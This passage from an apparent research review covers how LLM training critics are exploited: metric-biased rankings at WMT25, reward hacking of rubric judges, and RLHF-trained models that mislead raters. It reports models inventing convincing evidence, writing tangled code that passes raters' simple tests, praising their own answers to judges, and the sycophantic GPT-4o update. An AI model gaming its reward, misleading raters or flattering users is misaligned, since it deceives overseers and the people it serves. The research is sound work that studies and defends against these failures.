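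This evidence covers only two language pairs, and the organizers list a single annotator for Czech. GPT-4.1 also judged its own translations. Even so, the differences are large, and they show how AutoRank could go wrong. For English–Czech, both LLM judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the three neural metrics scored it below and outweighed them. Combining several metrics does little to correct errors that most of them share.

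### Re-ranking without further training

The organizers warned about this kind of bias before the human results came in. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) wrote that automated rankings may favour systems that re-rank their outputs by generating several translations and using a metric to choose one.

There are two common ways to do this. Quality-estimation re-ranking is best-of-n sampling with a metric that needs no human translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding compares the candidates with one another. For a metric M, it chooses the translation y with the highest value of

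average of M(y, y′) over the other candidates y′

The winner is the candidate closest to the rest, as measured by the metric. This can exclude unusual translations, but the metric's errors still affect the choice. If the organizers rank systems with the same metric or a related one, a re-ranked system has an advantage that readers may not notice. Best-of-16 sampling has the same problem, as described earlier.

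Laniqo used both methods, and its English–Czech results fit the warning well. But re-ranking doesn't always do harm. The 14-billion-parameter model Algharb also used both methods, yet people ranked it first for English–Chinese, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, although AutoRank had placed it lower. The organizers saw drops like Shy-hunyuan-MT's in several other systems, at least some of which used metrics for training or re-ranking. A good underlying model can evidently outweigh the bias, so the effect of re-ranking is hard to estimate from a list of finished systems.

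### Critics at the 2026 conference

The organizers again chose human evaluation for the next competition, according to the task description from WMT (2026).

The 2026 conference also tested the metrics against human ratings. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent on its latest translation models, reproduces some of the results. Each figure below averages two measures, one of how well a metric's scores for individual passages match people's, and one of how well it ranks whole systems. Higher is better.

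| Metric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | 0.736 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.681 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.575 |

XCOMET-XXL, the metric in Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward, agreed with human ratings less well than chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Developers have used neural metrics for years to train and re-rank their systems, so the remaining differences in score may increasingly reflect the metrics' errors. Another plausible reason is that the conference now uses passages of about 100 words, while researchers have mostly established the reliability of these metrics on single sentences. The figures don't separate the two effects.

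LLM judges did much better, and developers are already using them as critics. By 2025, some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a training reward. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, which had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and chose the one with the most wins. In tests on the 2025 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. If many developers optimise for LLM judges, those judges' agreement with people could fall as well.

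Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, replaces human preferences with a quality-estimation model. It improved translations in human evaluation as well as on automated metrics. Like the comparisons of ReST with its starting model, this result shows that training on a metric can improve a generator's output in ways people value. It does not show how long the improvement would continue over further rounds.

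### Different systems and successive rounds

WMT25 can't show whether reinforcement learning made people rate Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations higher or lower, because that would require human ratings of the same model before and after the training. The system lost to Gemini in most pairs, but it might have lost by more without reinforcement learning. Its success against other small models suggests that its training as a whole worked well, though fine-tuning on translations may explain most of that success. The system was trained with GRPO rather than by repeated fine-tuning on accepted outputs, so its results are only indirect evidence about methods like ReST.

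A proper comparison of rounds would also need many ratings. In a test described in *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators who had specialised in English scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. If these differences between annotators were independent, it would take about 1,900 ratings of each version for a 1-point improvement between two rounds to equal two standard errors. WMT25 collected between 326 and 450 ratings per system for most language pairs. That is enough to detect the 14-point gap between Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini in Icelandic, but too few to detect a typical small change from one round to the next.

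Agreement between annotators also varied by language. At WMT25, the correlation between two annotators' scores for the same passages averaged 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's low rank in Japanese is less certain than in Arabic. Some of this noise would disappear if the same people rated all the rounds of one generator, on the same source texts and in random order. Gulcehre and colleagues came closest to such a test, but they ran only two Grow steps, so they could not show whether human ratings would have kept falling, levelled off or recovered in later rounds.

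## Whether a stronger critic is enough: evidence from rubric scoring

At the 2026 translation conference, LLM judges matched human ratings much better than most neural metrics did. If late training rewards a critic's mistakes, developers could switch to a critic that makes fewer. Rubric scoring is a good way to test this remedy because researchers can keep the criteria fixed and change only the model that applies them.

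### From rubric to reward

In rubric scoring, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that count in the answer's favour. Some criteria have negative weights because they describe faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

R = (positive weights met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

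Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for a dose based on body weight and 3 for explaining when to see a doctor. Recommending aspirin has a weight of −4, so an answer earns 4 points for not recommending it. An answer that gives the dose and doesn't recommend aspirin, but doesn't explain when to see a doctor, scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. Adding a sentence with that explanation raises the score to 1. Adding five rambling paragraphs that contain the same sentence would also raise it to 1, because no criterion penalises rambling.

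The training studies in this section use such rewards in GRPO, which compares answers within a group. GRPO is online reinforcement learning, whereas methods like ReST fine-tune on filtered outputs, so the results apply to those methods only indirectly, although the question about rising scores is the same.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each field, they did two runs with identical settings except for the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in the other.

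A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results with the same rubrics but took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. They calculated the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
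|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge with 83% agreement can still be wrong about 39% of new credits because most criteria are unmet at the start, which leaves many chances for false credit. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%. If the panel accepted 30% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would credit 33.5%, and almost a third of those credits would be false. The share of credits that are false matters more than overall agreement because training rewards the model for each credit.

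The rejected share may rise partly because, once a generator stops improving, more of its new credits come from chance differences between one answer and the next, and these may be false more often. The panel's scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Training with the weak judge still produced a better model than the original by the panel's standard, but the later rewards led to no further improvement.

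The pattern is the same on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text says a quarter). The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

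A larger generator did not solve the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started with about 39% of new credits rejected, and that share rose by about 25 points. The panel gave the larger models higher scores overall.

The strong judge gave about one-seventh as many false credits as the weaker judge, but they were of the same kinds. Of 53,447 false credits, 36% were full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, 35% were for something the answer had only implied, and 29% were for a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These proportions barely changed during training. A generator could therefore exploit the strong judge in the same ways, though it would have fewer opportunities.

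Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They put the rubric in the generator's own prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the generator learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the difference closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Developers can use it to detect when a judge's errors have begun to dominate, but not to find a fault in the rubric, because it uses the rubric as the standard.

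### Good marks on an incomplete rubric

The rubric turned out to be a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it judged the same pairs without it.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

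| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded answers for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average length of answers almost tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

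Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was not higher.

A stronger judge makes fewer errors in applying a rubric, but it doesn't add the important things the rubric omits. Let s be the share of criteria that an answer meets, e the judge's error, and u the value of everything the rubric leaves out. Training raises the judge's score, s + e, but readers care about s + u. If answers meet more criteria by getting longer and less focused, training can lower u even when e is zero. In the earlier theory of repeated selection, this is a negative covariance between the score and human ratings.

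The overall rating still fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. Part of the decline therefore came from the weaker judge's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact sizes of these declines are uncertain.

The panel still had criteria to follow when it judged without the rubric. Its prompt listed the qualities in the table and included an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. A patient might give more weight to completeness, and crowdworkers in earlier studies often preferred longer answers. The result shows that the rubric and a reasonable general standard can lead to opposite judgments, but not which of them patients would agree with.

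### Biases planted in the judge

In the experiments so far, the researchers had to infer the judge's errors from disagreement with other models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known errors instead. Their training reward was

score from an ordinary rubric judge + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a set format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

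In six of the eight runs, the generator learned to exploit the bias. The table gives the odds ratio for the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
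| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On each dataset, the generator learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded was already more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers spreads such a feature even before the bonus has much effect. There were only six runs, but the explanation is plausible, and it implies that a serious bias may not show up in a short trial. Self-praise appeared only after more than 450 steps and then did the most harm. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the other two biases, the model finished above its starting score, at 43.2 and 44.4.

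The bonus was large, at 0.5, so real judges may be harder to exploit. But a similar fault has appeared without anyone planting it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that gave answers high scores for containing claims of their own correctness. When the researchers regraded the answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. After 600 steps of one run, all eight answers received full marks for 41% of questions. For those questions, the rubric score provides no training signal for GRPO, because every answer's score equals the group's average.

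Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation without seeing the planted bias or the separate scores. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. They tested it only on runs with a single strong bias, which is probably easier to find than several weak ones.

### Dropping criteria at random

Developers who can't afford a strong judge can try to make a weak one harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

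Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. An answer that relies on one trick therefore gets a noisier reward than one that is better in several ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as a proven mechanism.

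They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, score the answers to separate test questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for generators with 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
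| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have had a better model than either dropout run produced later. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who don't know where the peak is.

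Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria are almost the same and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block raises that chance to 50%, and this version scored higher in both fields at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered scores instead. Late in medical training, the weighted version scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training.

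All of these scores come from a stronger model marking listed criteria. They show that dropout reduces exploitation of a weak judge's errors, but dropping criteria can't add a standard that the rubric lacks.

### Attacking rubrics before training

Language models write many of the rubrics now in use, so a strong judge may be applying another model's mistakes. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) test for this with questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence. One asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the absence of trials as a probability of 0.0%. A second model, instructed to get the highest score it could, gave that figure and received 100 out of 100. An honest answer that explained that the evidence supported no figure received 36.

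Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. An attack succeeded if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Success rates ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Stronger models wrote rubrics that were harder to exploit, but every model's rubrics could sometimes be exploited. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on a checked list of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited. Opus 5's rate fell from 36% to 22% when the rubric writers were asked to reward faithful use of evidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

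These questions are deliberately extreme, and an attacker that can read the rubric has an advantage over a generator in ordinary training. The success rate also depends heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, the same attacks succeeded 33% of the time when Claude Opus 5 was the judge, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use such attacks to repair rubrics, with a method called RubricArmor. A model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second model confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, one rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds the missing check. The process runs for up to seven rounds and hardly lengthens the rubrics.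 In one set, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the repair model described possible faults without writing an answer that had them, so most of the benefit depended on having a concrete bad answer.

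They also used the rubrics to train three small generators. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with four other ways of writing rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% before training to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the next-best method. This win rate corrects for length, so padding probably doesn't explain the advantage. No scores were published for the course of training, so we can't tell whether better rubrics delay or prevent a late decline.

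RubricArmor revises the rubric once, before training begins. A generator may later find faults that the attacking model missed, which is a reason to retrain or revise critics during the loop.

### When the checking judges are models too

Language models produced every gold score in these training experiments, but Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies passes and failures. A perfect score is 100.

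| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, when unanimous in rejecting | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These figures support the ranking of the two training judges. They give much less reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the experts about as well as the panel did. The experts might therefore have agreed with either one on the 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits that the panel rejected. The experts also marked only older answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and errors may be harder to spot in answers from a generator trained to satisfy a rubric.

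Using three judges from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on 5,003 rubric decisions. On HealthBench, three inexpensive LLM judges were right 70% to 80% of the time. The paper also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors.

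On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven datasets. For essays by language learners, the average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters agreed with one another at 0.50. The judges' errors don't explain all such gaps. On one set of dialogue replies, human raters agreed with one another at 0.36, slightly less than the judges agreed with them (0.39). Human raters may also follow conventions that aren't in the written criteria.

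Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 judges. Kohli's main tests did not involve rubrics, so the figure for Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could be higher or lower.

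A shared rubric can create agreement between judges. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models score writing tasks. When each model wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at about 0.24 on average. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, raised this to about 0.62, even though each model still wrote its own criteria. In one case, all three gave more than 9 out of 10 to a business plan for a Chinese tutoring company in a line of business the government had banned in 2021. The study had no human ratings, so lower agreement doesn't show that the separate rubrics were better. But the results suggest that a training judge and a panel will agree partly because they use the same rubric.

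Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates of false credit as a lower bound, because they count a credit as false only when all three panel models reject it. The true rates are higher if the panel misses the same errors as the training judge. But if language models apply criteria more strictly than people do, some of the rejected credits were deserved. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and the LLM judges gave lower marks on average than human raters on six of the seven sets with several levels.

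The panel's preference for the original model is harder to explain by the best-known shared biases. LLM judges tend to favour long, polished answers, which should have helped the trained model. However, the prompt warned against padding, which may have reversed this bias. Experts could settle the question by comparing the two models' answers without seeing the rubric, but Mahmoud and colleagues asked them only to mark individual criteria.

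## Whether human ratings are the right measure

Human ratings have so far been the standard for judging critics. But raters have limited time and knowledge, and a generator trained against a critic with the same weaknesses may win their approval without writing better outputs. Raters may judge an output differently after a quick read than after checking it, and either judgment can be wrong about whether the output is correct or useful. Most of the studies in which people preferred models trained with automated critics measured only quick approval.

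For outputs that are either right or wrong, a short formula connects approval with correctness. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and f the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half of a generator's outputs are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Raters then accept 60% of all outputs. If training makes the wrong outputs more convincing, so that raters accept 65% of them, overall acceptance rises to 72.5%, although half the outputs are still wrong.

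### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, taken from the QuALITY collection, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

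The researchers trained both models with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of answers with supporting arguments. For programming, raters in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the critic rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of the problem's own tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

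| Task and critic | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. Each additional wrong output that raters accept raises both approval and their error rate, while each additional correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness had stayed constant, the rise in approval due to wrong outputs would be half the sum of the rises in approval and error rate. That is 8.4 of the 9.4 points in the first row, and nearly all of the extra approval in programming. In the second row, raters ended up wrong more often than right.

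Carelessness doesn't explain why raters made more errors. They used the full three minutes with both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's outputs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters relied on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the reference tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the reference tests, but often failed the first test a rater tried.

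When the researchers used correctness itself as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. The training method could evidently improve these models, so the problem was the critics. In the earlier experiments on overoptimization, human or gold scores fell while the critic's score rose, which at least warned developers. Here human approval rose too, so there was no such warning. However, the models were small, and each task had only one time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how much longer raters would have needed to catch the errors.

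### Confident writing and factual errors

Raters can see an output's style at once, but checking its facts takes work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what happens when style and accuracy conflict. They had several language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Instructions hidden from raters made some outputs authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors. Their pay rates imply they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of outputs. The researchers also checked 300 outputs carefully themselves.

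| Style | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers judged authoritative outputs the most accurate, but the researchers judged them the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the differences within their column could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained that way.

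Overall quality scores, which came from a separate group of crowdworkers, did little to correct the problem because they rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). In a related test, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. First impressions may also affect how crowdworkers mark errors. When Hosking and colleagues paired a prompt with an answer to a different one, crowdworkers marked the answer down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although its facts were no less true.

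A reward model trained on such judgments would probably learn to reward confidence, and repeated selection would then make the language model sound more confident. There is little direct evidence for this. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but these were finished models that differed in many ways.

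### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

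The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which score answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

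The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27 it was clear that the model was flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

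This is a company's own account of an update with several changes, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. The expert testers' success may also look more impressive in hindsight, since testers may have had similar vague doubts about updates that caused no trouble. But the case shows that an update can score well offline and win real users' approval, yet behave in ways that the developer judges harmful within days.

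OpenAI then changed its process so that behavioural problems can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. By August, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward. On an offline test, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early tests on live traffic, it was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The live results are reassuring because they come from ordinary conversations, but the sycophancy score is now also a critic, and a model could learn to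 exploit it like any other.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, and a controlled experiment had already measured how misleading such feedback can be. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train two copies of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. A larger language model played both the customer and the judge. It judged one copy straight after the conversation and the other after learning more about how the purchase had turned out.

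The researchers then recruited 200 people. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features were hidden. They decided whether to buy a product and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

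| Judge's feedback in training | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants received about equal immediate ratings, and a difference appeared only when people learned what they had bought. More time to read the conversation would not have helped, because it did not contain the facts they needed. The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, since real shoppers can often look up a product's features elsewhere. But it may take months to find out whether advice about health, money or relationships was useful.

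### Correcting the examples instead of rewarding approval

If quick judgments are unreliable, developers might use them in a less damaging way. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two uses of the same kind of judgment. In most of the experiments, a small model stood in for an unreliable person. It wrote the example answers for a larger model's initial training, and then compared pairs of answers. One small model, with 2 billion parameters, supervised a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where the researchers could check the results against known answers.

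Several rounds of DPO on these unreliable comparisons brought little or no improvement, although DPO worked when the comparisons were always right. The larger model learned the supervisor's mistakes when the KL penalty was weak, and a strong penalty kept it from unlearning the errors in its original examples.

The alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to correct the training examples. The researchers split the examples in half and fine-tuned a model on each half. Each model then wrote new answers for the other half, and the supervisor compared each new answer with the existing one. In each round, the researchers replaced up to 15% of the dataset with new answers the supervisor preferred, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the result. Refinement did better than DPO in all four settings that used simulated supervisors. These settings covered mathematics, database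 queries and instruction following.

A short calculation shows how accurate the supervisor has to be. Let p be the share of existing answers that are correct, s the share of new answers that are correct, and q the chance that the supervisor picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. If the two answers' errors are independent and there is no limit on replacements, the share of correct examples changes by

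q × (1 − p) × s − (1 − q) × p × (1 − s)

When the original and new answers are equally likely to be correct, a round of refinement improves the dataset if the supervisor picks the correct answer more than half the time in cases where only one of the two is correct. If 40% of each set is correct and the supervisor picks correctly in 60% of those cases, a round raises the share of correct answers by 4.8 percentage points. But if only 30% of the new answers are correct, the same supervisor makes the dataset slightly worse. Refinement can therefore work even when the supervisor makes many mistakes, but not when persuasive wrong answers lead it to choose wrongly more than half the time, as seems to have happened to some of the raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

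Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people under time pressure. Participants had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One participant explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds, refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did.

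GPT-4o judged those final results, so they don't show that people would prefer the refined model. The comparisons were also fairly easy, and by the second round participants were choosing fewer of the model's answers. The experiments with checkable answers are better evidence. In them, a method much like ReST-EM, which fine-tunes a fresh model on selected outputs, did better than one that trains the model directly towards what the supervisor prefers. The comparisons were still essential, because accuracy fell when the researchers replaced examples without using them.

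### Longer, expert and assisted rating

Defenders of human ratings can reply that all these raters were rushed, untrained or missing information. Professionals with enough time should do better, as the translators and linguists at WMT25 probably did, but their ratings take a lot of time to collect. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work, experts compared unlabelled documents from their own occupation and took more than an hour per comparison on average. They still agreed with one another only 71% of the time, while an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% needs 2,500 comparisons, which at an hour each would take one expert more than a year of full-time work for every round.

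Tools can reduce the effort of careful checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority votes 71.3%. Using the majority votes for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

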